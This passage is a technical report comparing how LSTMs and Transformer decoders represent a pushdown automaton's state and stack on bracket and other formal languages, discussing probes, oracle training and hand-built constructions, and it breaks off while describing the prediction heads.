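# Decoding a pushdown automaton's state and stack from LSTM and Transformer hidden vectors

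## The question, the automaton and the two networks

A pushdown automaton (PDA) is an abstract machine that reads a string of symbols from left to right and has two kinds of memory, a control state and a stack. The control state takes one of a fixed, finite set of values. The stack is a pile of symbols that the machine can change only by adding a symbol to the top (a push) or removing the top symbol (a pop). The PDA is the standard textbook model of a machine that processes nested structure, such as brackets inside brackets or clauses inside clauses. PDAs recognise exactly the context-free languages, which are those that a grammar of simple rewriting rules can generate.

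Neural networks also process nested structure, although the ordinary kinds have no built-in stack. This report covers two of these, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), introduced in 1997, and the Transformer, introduced in 2017 and used in today's language models. At each position $t$ of a string, both produce a hidden vector $h_t$, a list of numbers from which the network computes its predictions. When such a network handles nested structure correctly, do its hidden vectors contain the control state and stack that a pushdown automaton would have at the same position?

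This is hard to settle in a large language model. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of why language models leave parentheses unbalanced in code they write, found that the task involved too many components to interpret one by one. Researchers therefore often train smaller networks on artificial languages, where the correct structure is known at every step. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained GPT-style Transformers on grammars whose sentences run to hundreds of symbols, and found the grammar's structure in the hidden vectors. Shi, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Bounded Context-Free-Grammar via LSTM and the Transformer*, compared the two networks by checking each against the state and stack of a PDA.

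### The automaton and a running example

Shi and colleagues define a PDA as a tuple $\langle Q, \Sigma, S, \delta, q_0, I, F\rangle$. $Q$ is the finite set of control states, $q_0$ the state in which the machine starts, and $F$ the set of accepting states. $\Sigma$ is the alphabet of the input, $S$ the alphabet of the stack, and $I$ the symbol that lies on the stack at the start. The transition function $\delta$ does the work:

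$$\delta(q, x, s) \to (q', s')$$

In state $q$, with input symbol $x$ and $s$ on top of the stack, the machine moves to state $q'$ and replaces $s$ with $s'$. Since ε is the empty symbol, a rule with $s = ε$ and $s' \neq ε$ is a push, a rule with $s \neq ε$ and $s' = ε$ is a pop, and a rule with ε in both places leaves the stack unchanged. When $x = ε$, the machine moves without consuming an input symbol.

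The machine's whole memory at one step is its configuration, which the lecture notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) define as the pair $(q, \gamma)$ of the current state and the current stack, written from bottom to top. A PDA can provide the correct state and stack for each step only if it is deterministic, meaning that each configuration allows at most one next move. A nondeterministic PDA can process the same string in several ways (DuSell and Chiang, 2023, *Stack Attention*), so the stack after a given symbol may have no single value.

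The language that most of this research uses is Dyck-(k,m), which Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, introduced. It consists of the correctly nested strings of k types of bracket with at most m brackets open at once. The number open after t symbols, the depth, is a simple count:

$$d(w_{1:t}) = \text{opening brackets in } w_{1:t} - \text{closing brackets in } w_{1:t}$$

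One control state is enough. For round brackets the rules are $\delta(q_0, \text{“(”}, ε) \to (q_0, \text{“(”})$, which pushes the opening bracket, and $\delta(q_0, \text{“)”}, \text{“(”}) \to (q_0, ε)$, which pops it. Square and curly brackets have the same two rules each. Here is what the automaton does with `( [ ] { } )`, a string of Dyck-(3,5):

| Step | Symbol read | Move | Stack afterwards, bottom to top | Depth |
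|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | push `(` | `(` | 1 |
| 2 | `[` | push `[` | `( [` | 2 |
| 3 | `]` | pop `[` | `(` | 1 |
| 4 | `{` | push `{` | `( {` | 2 |
| 5 | `}` | pop `{` | `(` | 1 |
| 6 | `)` | pop `(` | empty | 0 |

The automaton is in the same configuration after steps 1, 3 and 5, although it has read a different string each time. It keeps no record of closed pairs and doesn't need one, because whatever may legally follow `(` may also follow `( [ ] { }`. If the third symbol had been `)`, the automaton would have rejected the string, because it has no rule for reading `)` with `[` on top of the stack. Acceptance must depend on the stack as well as the state, since an automaton with a single state is in that state after both `(` and `( )`. In DuSell and Chiang's definition, the stack must be back to its starting symbol at the end of the string.

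### Why the stack has a maximum height

A PDA's stack can in general grow without limit, but a network's hidden vector has a fixed size. If each of its d numbers takes up p bits, as Hewitt and colleagues reason, the vector can take at most $2^{pd}$ different values. An unlimited stack has infinitely many possible contents, so some different stacks must share a vector. A failure caused by this limit would not be specific to LSTMs or Transformers, so Shi and colleagues bound the stack to study what the networks do before they reach it.

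They also argue that real nesting is shallow, with fewer than 100 levels in natural and even programming languages. Clauses nest far less deeply than that. Karlsson (2007), in *Constraints on multiple center-embedding of clauses*, analysed 119 examples from seven European languages in which clauses sit in the middle of other clauses more than one level deep. The deepest in writing had three levels, and speech had practically no multiple embedding. Sentences like "The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt" did not occur.

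Because at most m brackets can be open, there are finitely many possible stacks, so a machine without a stack could do the same job by giving each possible stack its own control state. Dyck-(3,5) would need 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 states. Saying that a network holds a stack is therefore a claim about how its memory is organised, namely that it has five slots, each holding one of three brackets or ε, rather than 364 unrelated codes. The difference matters more for larger languages. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained Transformers on 10,000 strings from Dyck-(20,10), which has more than ten trillion possible stacks. A network that handles new strings after such training can hardly have learned a separate code for every stack. It must reuse something from one stack to the next, though not necessarily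 a set of slots.

### Three more languages

Chomsky and Schützenberger proved that any context-free language can be obtained from a Dyck (bracket) language by filtering it with a finite-state machine and renaming symbols. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) cites this theorem as a reason to study Dyck languages. Dyck is a limited test, however, because its automaton has a single state, which makes predicting the state trivial. Shi and colleagues add three languages that place different demands on the state and the stack.

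- $a^n b^n$: every run of n a's comes before exactly n b's, as in `aabb`. The automaton has two states, and its stack only ever holds a's, so the stack amounts to a counter.
- Parity: strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 0s. Two states do all the work and the stack stays unused.
- $(wcw^r)^n$: up to n blocks, each made of a string w, the marker c, and w in reverse, as in `xyzczyx`. Here w has at most m characters from a vocabulary of k. The automaton pushes in one state and pops in the other, so it needs both memories.

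The last of these needs its marker because an automaton reading from left to right would otherwise have to guess where the middle of the block was, and the language would have no deterministic PDA to supply the labels.

### The LSTM

An LSTM reads one symbol at a time and carries two vectors from step to step, the hidden vector $h_t$ and a cell state $c_t$. Let $x_t$ be the vector that represents the current symbol, and let $z_t$ be the previous hidden vector $h_{t-1}$ and $x_t$ joined end to end. The update is then:

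$$f_t = \sigma(W_f z_t + b_f)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(W_i z_t + b_i)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o z_t + b_o)$$
$$g_t = \tanh(W_g z_t + b_g)$$
$$c_t = i_t \odot g_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}$$
$$h_t = \tanh(c_t) \odot o_t$$

Training sets the matrices W and the vectors b. The function σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The first three lines compute the gates. The forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of each entry of the old cell state is kept, the input gate $i_t$ controls how much of the new candidate $g_t$ is added, and the output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the new cell state appears in $h_t$.

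At step 3 of the running example, an LSTM could pop `[` with a forget gate near 0 on the entries that hold `[` and near 1 on the entries that hold `(`. Experiments are needed to tell whether training produces such a mechanism. The last equation also allows a stack symbol to be stored in $c_t$ while an output gate near 0 keeps it out of $h_t$. A classifier that reads only $h_t$, the vector Shi and colleagues use, would miss the symbol at that step.

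### The Transformer, as decoder and as encoder

A Transformer has no vector that it updates from one symbol to the next. It starts with a vector for every symbol in the string and adds a positional encoding, a pattern of numbers that marks the symbol's place. Each layer then mixes information between positions by attention. Every position gets a query, a key and a value, all computed from its current vector. With these stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, and with $d_k$ for the length of a key, attention is:

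$$\mathrm{att}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V$$

The product $QK^\top$ gives a score to each pair of positions. The softmax turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output for a position is the weighted average of the values. A layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel and passes the result at each position through a small feed-forward network. These heads are unrelated to the prediction heads below. The last layer's output at position t is $h_t$.

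A decoder and an encoder differ in the mask M. In a decoder, $M_{ij}$ is −∞ whenever position j comes after position i, which gives every later symbol zero weight. An encoder has no such mask, so each position can use the whole string. At step 4 of the running example, a decoder's $h_4$ depends only on `( [ ] {`, while an encoder's $h_4$ can also depend on the `} )` that follows.

Because an encoder also sees the symbols after the current position, it could work out the correct stack from the end of the string. In a balanced string, the unmatched closing brackets among the remaining symbols give the stack from the top down: `}` and then `)` imply `{` on top of `(`. A machine that reads from left to right cannot use this method. The encoder's input also includes the next symbol, so its success at predicting that symbol is weak evidence of anything. The decoder is therefore the fairer match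 for both the PDA and the LSTM. *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn, 2025) calls its network an encoder but applies the causal mask, so the network counts as a decoder here.

### Frozen probes and jointly trained heads

A probe trained on a frozen network's hidden vectors tests whether the network encodes a state and a stack after ordinary training, while a head trained jointly with the network tests whether it can be made to encode them.

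To fit a frozen probe, a researcher trains the network on its usual task, fixes its weights, and runs it on many strings. The researcher then pairs each hidden vector with the automaton's label for the same position and fits a separate classifier to predict the label from the vector. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews this method, which is common in the study of language models. Tiwari and colleagues applied it to a one-layer Transformer with hidden vectors of 64 numbers, which they had trained only to predict the set of symbols that could come next. They fitted probes on 8,000 strings of 2 to 50 symbols and held back 2,000 for validation. Their label was stack depth, so the correct outputs for the running example would be 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0. Depth gives much less information than the stack's contents, since `( [` and `( {` both have depth 2.

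Probe classifiers vary in power. Tiwari and colleagues tried feed-forward probes of several sizes, while Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, used a linear probe, $Wh + b$, with one output for each possible depth. A probe's success depends on both what the vector contains and what the classifier can extract from it. It does not show whether the network uses the information, which Sharma and colleagues set out to measure.

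Shi and colleagues attach several small feed-forward networks, called heads, to $h_t$ and train them jointly with the main network. One head predicts the next symbol, another the control state, and the rest the contents of the stack. Training uses a combined loss, so an error in a stack prediction changes the weights that produced $h_t$ as well as those of the head. They call this oracle training, where the oracle is the known automaton that supplies the labels. They run one version in which each head gets its own segment of $h_t$ and another in which each head gets the whole vector. At step 4 of the running example, the targets are the next symbol `}`, the state $q_0$, and five stack slots, which from the bottom up hold `(`, `{`, ε, ε and ε.

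## What each network must carry forward to behave like the automaton

An LSTM can use what it has read only through its hidden vector $h_t$ and cell state $c_t$. A Transformer decoder keeps the vectors it computed at every earlier position and can attend to them at any later step. The LSTM therefore needs to store much more of the stack at position t than the Transformer does to make the same predictions.

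### Why an LSTM must keep different stacks apart

If an LSTM has the same pair $(h_t, c_t)$ after reading `( [` as after reading `( {`, it will treat the two prefixes alike from then on, because its next update depends only on that pair and the next symbol. The suffix `] )` correctly closes `( [`, but `]` is illegal after `( {`. The LSTM would give `]` the same probability in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

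For any two different stacks, the suffix that closes all the brackets on one, from the top down, fails on the other. It meets a bracket of the wrong type, runs out of brackets to close, or leaves some open. With `(` and `( (`, for example, the suffix `)` completes the first string and leaves the second unfinished. The LSTM must distinguish these two cases because Hewitt and colleagues count the end of the string among the symbols that a network has to predict. The closing suffix never has more than m symbols, so the argument doesn't depend on the network handling very long strings.

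The LSTM must also distinguish control states. In $a^n b^n$, the prefixes `a` and `aab` both leave a single `a` on the stack, but another `a` can follow only the first. An LSTM that is correct on all continuations must therefore give every configuration its own $(h_t, c_t)$, unless the automaton has redundant states that no suffix can tell apart.

For Dyck-(k,m), which has a single control state, the number of configurations is the number of possible stacks:

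$$\sum_{d=0}^{m} k^d = \frac{k^{m+1}-1}{k-1}$$

Specifying one of the 364 stacks of Dyck-(3,5) thus takes about 8.5 bits. Hewitt and colleagues give the number of stacks as $k^{m+1}-1$, which is exact only for two types of bracket. Their lower bound on the vector's size uses only the $k^m$ full stacks. A vector of d numbers with p bits each can distinguish these only if $2^{pd} \geq k^m$, so $d \geq (m \log_2 k)/p$. The bound holds for any rule that updates such a vector one symbol at a time.

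In practice the bound is easy to meet. Even Dyck-(20,10), with its ten trillion possible stacks, needs only about 43 bits, which fit in two 32-bit numbers. An LSTM with a hundred units has far more space than that, so the open question is how it represents the stack.

### Codes that a probe could miss

The argument guarantees that some function recovers the stack from $(h_t, c_t)$, but that function may be complicated. Hewitt and colleagues mention an earlier construction by Korsky and Berwick that stores a whole stack in the digits of a single number, pushing by division and popping by multiplication.

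Suppose a number x encodes a stack of three bracket types, with `(`, `[` and `{` as the digits 1, 2 and 3. The empty stack is x = 0, and each push replaces x with (x + digit)/4. The stack `( [` then has the value 0.5625, and `{ [` has the value 0.6875. The top symbol is easy to read because `[` is on top whenever x lies between 0.5 and 0.75. The symbol underneath is much harder to read. Stacks of height two with `(` at the bottom have the values 0.3125, 0.5625 and 0.8125, and those with `[` or `{` at the bottom have values between and above these. A linear probe on x can assign each symbol only one continuous interval, so it would fail to read the lower symbol even though x determines the stack exactly.

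The argument also doesn't require equal stacks to have equal vectors. The automaton has the same configuration after steps 1, 3 and 5 of the running example, but an LSTM may have a different vector after each and still predict perfectly. However, a trained LSTM is rarely right on all continuations. If it makes mistakes on rare, deep strings, it may have given the same vector to some of the different stacks that occur in them.

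### An LSTM that hides most of its stack

Hewitt and colleagues also show how an LSTM could hold the stack, by choosing its weights by hand. They divide the cell state into m slots of k units each, with the bottom of the stack in slot 1. To push a bracket, the network offers it to every slot, and the input gate admits it only to the lowest free one. To pop, the forget gate erases the highest occupied slot. The output gate then lets only the top of the stack through to $h_t$. For the start of the running example, this gives:

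| Step | Symbol read | Occupied slots in $c_t$ | Occupied slots in $h_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | slot 1: `(` | slot 1: `(` |
| 2 | `[` | slot 1: `(`, slot 2: `[` | slot 2: `[` |
| 3 | `]` | slot 1: `(` | slot 1: `(` |
| 4 | `{` | slot 1: `(`, slot 2: `{` | slot 2: `{` |

The LSTM's gates at each step receive only $h_{t-1}$ and the new symbol, but these are enough to update the stack. The top symbol's position in $h_{t-1}$ gives the stack's height, which determines which slot to fill or erase.

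This LSTM generates Dyck-(3,5) without error, yet its hidden vector $h_t$ takes only 16 different values (three bracket types at five depths, plus the empty stack), while its cell state $c_t$ takes 364. A probe on $c_t$ would recover the whole stack. A probe on $h_t$ could recover only the depth and the top bracket. It couldn't reliably identify the brackets below, since `( [` and `{ [` produce the same $h_t$.

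With one unit per bracket type, the construction takes mk units, or 15 for Dyck-(3,5). A binary code for the brackets reduces this when k is large. Hewitt and colleagues pair each bracket's binary code with its inverse, because in a plain binary code the pattern for one bracket can contain all the 1s of another's, and a linear output layer would then confuse them. With a few constant units added, the total is $3m\lceil\log_2 k\rceil - m$. For 100,000 bracket types and a depth of 3, that is 150 units, whereas a network with a separate unit for every stack would need about $10^{20}$ by their estimate. The total matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, so both are of order $m \log k$.

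LSTMs of exactly this size were then trained on languages with up to 128 bracket types and a depth of 3 or 5. After 20 million training symbols, their error in closing brackets was below one in ten thousand, even on strings longer than any in training. For the larger languages, training had covered only a small fraction of the possible stacks. This accuracy doesn't show that the LSTMs found the hand-built layout. *On Efficiently Representing Regular Languages as RNNs* (2024) extends the construction to any language whose automaton keeps m selected symbols and updates them by simple rules, so the compact encoding isn't limited to bracket languages.

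The layout can differ even between recurrent networks. The Elman network, an older design, has no gates or cell state, so it has to keep the entire stack in $h_t$. In their Elman construction, Hewitt and colleagues put the top of the stack in the first slot, and each push or pop shifts the rest. A probe with labels numbered from the bottom of the stack would therefore have to read the same bracket from a different slot at each stack depth.

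### Why the argument fails for a decoder

The argument about the LSTM relied on the prefix affecting later predictions only through $(h_t, c_t)$. In a Transformer decoder, $h_t$ is the last layer's output at position t, and it is used only to predict the next symbol. Position t+1 attends instead to the outputs of lower layers at earlier positions. Two prefixes can share the same $h_t$ and lead to different later predictions, because subsequent positions can still attend to the original brackets.

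So what does $h_t$ have to contain? After `( [` and after `{ [`, the legal next symbols are the same: `]` or any opening bracket. In Dyck-(3,5) there are only seven different sets of legal next symbols. One belongs to the empty stack. With one to four brackets open, there is one for each type of bracket on top, and with five open, three more, because no further opening bracket is allowed. A decoder that predicts these sets perfectly needs fewer than 3 bits in $h_t$, where the LSTM needs 8.5 bits in its two vectors. (It needs more if the probabilities in the training strings depend on the depth in some other way.)

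*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) argues that training gives a transformer no incentive to summarise past symbols at every step, because attention can look them up when they become relevant. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) formalises this argument. It defines a belief state as a vector from which one could generate the whole rest of the string with the right probabilities, and proves that a network can predict every next symbol exactly without having one in its last layer. Its experiment is less convincing. Probes on an ordinary decoder failed to recover all the future steps of a path through a graph, but that decoder had also failed to learn the task.

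*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) gives a cleaner example, in which a Transformer learned to predict strings of repeated three-bit blocks. The first two bits of each block are random, and the third depends on both. The possible histories fall into 36 belief states, many of which share the same next-symbol probabilities. A linear regression could not recover these belief states from any single layer, including the last, but it could from all the layers joined together. So a network can retain distinctions that its final vector lacks, and a probe of $h_t$ alone would miss them.

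The study suggests that the layers at each position must together contain all the information about the past that is needed later. This isn't strictly necessary for bracket strings, because a two-layer decoder can process them without it.

### Counting depth and looking up the top

Yao and colleagues constructed that decoder. It never builds a stack, and it works in two steps, one per layer.

1. The first layer computes the depth. Every position attends equally to itself and all earlier positions, counting +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one. At step 5 of the running example, after `( [ ] { }`, the average is 1/5. The rest of the layer removes the division by 5 and turns the depth d into an angle, $\theta(d) = \arctan\frac{d}{m+2-d}$. It stores this as the pair $\mathbf{d} = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, because two such pairs have their largest dot product when the depths are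 equal.
2. The second layer fetches the top of the stack. From position i, it gives each earlier position j (and i itself) the score

$$20m^2\,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j) + \frac{j}{n} + 2o_j$$

Here n is the length of the string, and $o_j$ is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one. The most recent opening bracket at the current depth gets the highest score. At step 5 the depth is 1, and the only opening bracket at depth 1 is the `(` at the start. That bracket is the top of the stack, so `)` is the closing bracket that may come next.

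In this network, the strings `( [` and `{ [` produce identical vectors at the second position in every layer, because the symbol, position and depth are the same and the second layer fetches the same `[`. No probe at that position could therefore recover the bottom bracket, even from all the layers together. The network still closes both strings correctly because it looks up the bottom bracket when it needs it.

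A Transformer decoder needs only about $\log k$ numbers per position in each layer, regardless of the maximum depth $m$, while a recurrent network needs about $m \log k$. Yao and colleagues count memory per position when they call this a memory advantage, but the decoder stores vectors for all $n$ positions. It also needs more precision as strings get longer, on the order of $\log n$ bits per number.

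In experiments on Dyck-(8,10), a two-layer Transformer with 30-dimensional vectors exceeded 95% accuracy on strings longer than those in training, while an LSTM needed 50 dimensions. Any stack in that language can be encoded in about 30 bits, so a lack of capacity can't explain why the smaller LSTMs did worse. They presumably had trouble learning to use the capacity they had.

Trained Transformers sometimes attend back to the last unmatched opening bracket. Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, trained two-layer networks with a causal mask to predict the set of legal next symbols. In the second layer, almost all the attention from each position went to that bracket. In `( [ ] { } )`, both `]` and `}` would attend to `(`. When no bracket was open, the attention went to a special symbol at the start of the string, which stood in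 for the empty stack.

For two types of bracket and strings of 76 to 100 symbols, the network with this start symbol got 93% of strings entirely right, compared with 15% for the network without it. Ebrahimi and colleagues also measured how often at least one attention head attended most strongly to the correct bracket. With the start symbol, this always happened at the training lengths, and on longer strings its frequency rose and fell with accuracy. Without the start symbol, it almost never happened, even at lengths where the network's predictions were almost perfect, so the look-up pattern is not the only way to get the right answers.

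### What a decoder cannot do

A Transformer decoder can't easily copy the automaton's method of updating the stack one symbol at a time. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, point out that each updated state must sit in a higher layer than the state it came from. A decoder that updated the stack at each of the six steps of the running example would therefore need a higher layer for each update, and would run out of layers on longer strings. Yao and colleagues' network avoids this because stack depth is a sum, which attention can compute over the whole prefix at once.

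That sum has to be ready before the look-up begins, which puts a one-layer Transformer at a disadvantage. In *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures*, Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues (2024) prove that a one-layer Transformer's size must grow in proportion to the string's length to recognize Dyck-(2,2), while a recurrent network of fixed size can do it. In their experiments, a one-layer Transformer of width 256 did well on strings of up to 100 symbols but had difficulty with longer ones, while LSTMs and two-layer Transformers of width 64 were nearly perfect at 400 symbols.

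The theorem doesn't explain that failure at 400 symbols, because by its formula even a layer of width 64 with one attention head and 32-bit numbers falls short only beyond about 8,600 symbols. The difficulty must lie in training. Whatever its cause, the failure matters for the comparison by Shi and colleagues, because their Transformers have one layer unless stated otherwise.

On other tasks, the Transformer has the advantage. If a network has to report which symbol stood at a given position in a string of length N, a recurrent network must carry the entire string in its hidden state, and Bhattamishra and colleagues show that its width must be at least N/p. A one-layer Transformer needs a width of only about $\log N$ because it can attend directly to that position. Bounded brackets suit the LSTM because they require it to carry very little information.

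An encoder has even less need to hold a stack, because it can also use later symbols. Yao and colleagues' other construction uses them to recognise Dyck-(k,m) with m + 1 layers. In each of the first m layers, every bracket's position attends to the nearest unmatched bracket on either side and checks whether the two form a pair. In the running example, the first layer matches `[ ]` and `{ }`, and the second matches the outer `( )`. The last layer checks that no bracket is left over or wrongly matched. Each position stores its own bracket, its place in the string and two bits for "matched" and "error", so the network can classify the whole string correctly without any position holding the stack.

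### The same score in the two networks

Suppose a frozen probe recovers the top of the stack from $h_t$ but not the lower slots, and scores the same on an LSTM and a Transformer decoder that both predict perfectly. The LSTM must still store the lower slots somewhere in $(h_t, c_t)$, so the probe was either applied to the wrong vector or too weak to decode them. The decoder may not store them at position $t$ at all, in which case a better probe would not recover them either.

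An LSTM that behaves like the automaton has to carry the stack forward in its state, so a perfect score would show that the stack is in an accessible form and that the output gate lets it through. A perfect score for the Transformer decoder would be more surprising, because it would show that $h_t$ contains more than the next prediction requires.

An extra training task can remove part of this difference. Teoh and colleagues train a decoder so that a small added network can predict $h_{t+1}$ from $h_t$ and the next symbol. If the predictions are exact, two prefixes with the same $h_t$ will have the same later vectors whenever the same symbols follow, as in an LSTM. The distinguishability argument then applies, and $h_t$ must differ for different stacks. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) adds the same task to a language model's training to make the model compress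 the preceding text.

Oracle training constrains $h_t$ more directly, because its prediction heads must predict every slot from that vector. An LSTM must therefore expose the lower slots through its output gate. A Transformer decoder must gather them, which it could do by extending Yao and colleagues' second layer to one attention head per slot. The head for slot j would retrieve the most recent opening bracket at depth j, and the slot would count as empty whenever the current depth is less than j. Such a decoder could get a perfect stack score by rebuilding the stack at every position, without pushing or popping anything.

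## Training with state and stack labels

Oracle training gives stack labels to a network that has no stack. In many earlier attempts to make a neural network behave like a PDA, researchers attached a real stack, and the network had to learn how to use it from whole strings, without stack labels.

### Networks with a stack attached

Sun, Giles and colleagues (1993), in *The Neural Network Pushdown Automaton*, connected a small recurrent network to an external stack. At each step the network receives the input symbol, its own previous state and the top of the stack. It outputs a new state and a number A between −1 and 1. A positive A pushes the current symbol, a negative A pops, and the size of A determines how much of a symbol moves. If A is 0.6 when the network reads `(`, six tenths of a `(` goes onto the stack. The stack uses fractions so that the network can be trained by gradient descent,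 the usual way to train a network, which adjusts the weights by tiny amounts and requires each adjustment to change the error slightly. If the stack took only whole symbols, a tiny adjustment would either leave it unchanged or change it by a whole symbol.

This network's training error was computed only at the end of each string, with no labels for when to push or pop. After a legal string, the network should be in a designated final state with an empty stack, and after an illegal one it should fail at least one of those conditions. For brackets of a single type, training this way on 50 strings of up to eight symbols was enough for the network to correctly classify every string of up to twenty.

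The language $wcw^r$ was much harder, partly because the label at the end of each string, legal or illegal, gave little guidance about the stack. For an illegal string such as `ab`, Sun and colleagues had no correct stack length to train towards, and in most runs the network did not learn to push every symbol. They eventually succeeded with a more complex network and some prior knowledge of the language. They trained the network to enter a "trap state" as soon as a string could no longer be legal.

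Other researchers gave the network more information about the automaton. Sun and colleagues recount that in 1989 Williams and Zipser trained a recurrent network to control the tape of a known Turing machine, using the correct action at each step as the target. In *The Neural State Pushdown Automata* (2019), Mali, Ororbia and Giles wrote known PDA transitions into a network's weights before training. They also repeated each string's "valid" or "invalid" label at every step.

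Shi and colleagues also supervise every step, but their labels specify only what the memory should contain after each symbol, not how the network should produce those contents.

### The labels

The oracle runs the PDA on a string and records the control state and the stack after each symbol. Since the stack's height varies and the network needs a fixed number of outputs, Shi and colleagues pad every stack to m slots with the empty symbol ε. To represent a half-full stack, the network must predict ε in the right slots. For the running example in Dyck-(3,5), the targets are:

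| Step | Symbol read | Next symbol | State | Slots 0–4, counted from the bottom | Slots 0–4, counted from the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | `[` | $q_0$ | `( ε ε ε ε` | `( ε ε ε ε` |
| 2 | `[` | `]` | $q_0$ | `( [ ε ε ε` | `[ ( ε ε ε` |
| 3 | `]` | `{` | $q_0$ | `( ε ε ε ε` | `( ε ε ε ε` |
| 4 | `{` | `}` | $q_0$ | `( { ε ε ε` | `{ ( ε ε ε` |
| 5 | `}` | `)` | $q_0$ | `( ε ε ε ε` | `( ε ε ε ε` |
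| 6 | `)` | none | $q_0$ | `ε ε ε ε ε` | `ε ε ε ε ε` |

Each row gives the state and stack after the automaton has read that row's symbol. One of the paper's diagrams gives them the index t and another t+1, but an LSTM or decoder could not be expected to predict the stack after the next symbol, because it hasn't seen that symbol yet.

If slot 0 is the bottom of the stack, a push or pop changes exactly one label. If slot 0 is the top, a push moves every symbol along by one slot and can change all the labels. For example, pushing `[` onto `( [ { (` changes all five labels, from `( { [ ( ε` to `[ ( { [ (`.

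Shi and colleagues number the stack slots from 0 but don't specify whether slot 0 is the top or the bottom. Their one worked example, from a parsing task, lists each stack from the bottom up, so slot 0 is probably the bottom. The instructions for their code, which shihui2010 published as *learn_cfg_with_neural_network*, don't specify the order either.

The choice of numbering could favour one of the networks. An LSTM's forget gate keeps or erases each entry of the cell state in place, which suits bottom numbering because each symbol stays in the same slot. With top numbering, the LSTM would probably have to move every stored symbol to new entries at each push, and it could do so only through the candidate $g_t$, which is computed from $h_{t-1}$ and the new symbol. Top numbering would be easier for a Transformer decoder that looks up each slot afresh. For slot j, it would search for the latest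 opening bracket at depth d − j, where d is the current depth, instead of at depth j + 1 as with bottom numbering.

The labels also depend on the choice of automaton. Another PDA for Dyck-(3,5) could accept the same strings while keeping the top bracket in its control state and only the rest on its stack. After `( [ ] {`, it would be in state `{` with `(` on its stack, whereas the automaton in the table is in $q_0$ with `( {` on its stack.

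There may also be no smallest automaton to use as the standard. Sun and colleagues point out that no general procedure reduces a PDA to a unique minimal version, although one exists for finite-state machines. The automaton they extracted from their bracket network had four states, two of which only checked at the end that the stack was empty. A stack score therefore measures agreement with one automaton's way of keeping track. Oracle training teaches the network that way, but training without the labels does not favor it over others.

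### Four languages

The languages differ in how much their labels ask of a network:

| Language | State labels | Stack labels | Settings tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(k,m) | always $q_0$ | k opening brackets, ε | k from 3 to 20, m from 2 to 40 |
| $a^n b^n$ | two states | `a`, ε | maximum length from 20 to 100 |
| Parity | two states | always ε | maximum length from 20 to 100 |
| $(wcw^r)^n$ | two states | k characters, ε | k from 3 to 10, m from 2 to 10, n from 2 to 20 |

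Dyck therefore tests only the stack, and Parity tests only the state. Two languages test both, and $(wcw^r)^n$ is the only one of them whose stack holds more than a count.

The automata for $a^n b^n$ and $(wcw^r)^n$ return from the second state to the first when a new block begins, and this move must require an empty stack. The published diagrams omit this condition and label the move as an ordinary push. Without the condition, the automaton for $(wcw^r)^n$ would not be deterministic, because on reading a character that matches the top of the stack, it could either pop or start a new block.

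For each setting, Shi and colleagues generated 50,000 strings for training and another 50,000 for testing. Some settings have fewer possible strings than that. For $(wcw^r)^n$ with m = 2 and n = 2, they instead enumerated all the strings, of which there are only 156 when k = 3 (assuming w has at least one character). They mention no exception for $a^n b^n$, but with a maximum length of 20 it has just 1,023 strings. If they drew both sets at random, nearly every test string was also a training string, and high accuracy at that length is little evidence of how well the networks handle new ones.

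The paper doesn't give the length of the Dyck strings. The example command from shihui2010 generates Dyck-(5,10) with at most 20 symbols per string. A balanced string of that length can have ten brackets open only if it starts with ten opening brackets in a row. If the published experiments used the same limit, the upper slots almost always held ε.

### The size of the hidden vector

Shi and colleagues set the length of $h_t$ by a formula:

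$$|h_t| = \alpha\,(|Q| + m|S|)$$

Here |Q| is the number of control states, m is the number of slots, and |S| is the number of stack symbols. The stack symbols are the whole input alphabet plus the starting symbol I and ε. The scale factor α is 1 in the main experiments. Dyck-(3,5) has one state, five slots and 6 + 2 = 8 stack symbols, so its hidden vector has 1 + 5 × 8 = 41 numbers.

This is more than enough to give every possible value of the state and of each slot its own number. Closing brackets never go onto the stack, so with only the three opening brackets and ε, 21 numbers would be enough. The same formula gives 1,681 numbers for Dyck-(20,40), the largest Dyck language, and two for Parity if m is 0. Because the vector grows with the language, a difference in accuracy between two languages may reflect the size of the network as well as the difficulty of the task.

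Besides the one-layer networks, Shi and colleagues trained larger versions with four layers and α = 4. Every input symbol starts as a vector of 2|Σ| numbers, or 12 for Dyck-(3,5). The Transformers have eight attention heads and a feed-forward network 32 units wide. They also use dropout at a rate of 0.1, so training randomly sets a tenth of the numbers in a layer to zero at each step. The usual Transformer design divides the vector evenly among the attention heads, but 41 numbers can't be divided evenly among eight heads. The paper doesn't give the width of each head, so anyone rebuilding the networks has to choose one.

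### The heads and the loss

Each prediction head is a feed-forward network with two layers:

$$\mathrm{head}(v) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2\,\sigma(W_1 v + b_1) + b_2\big)$$

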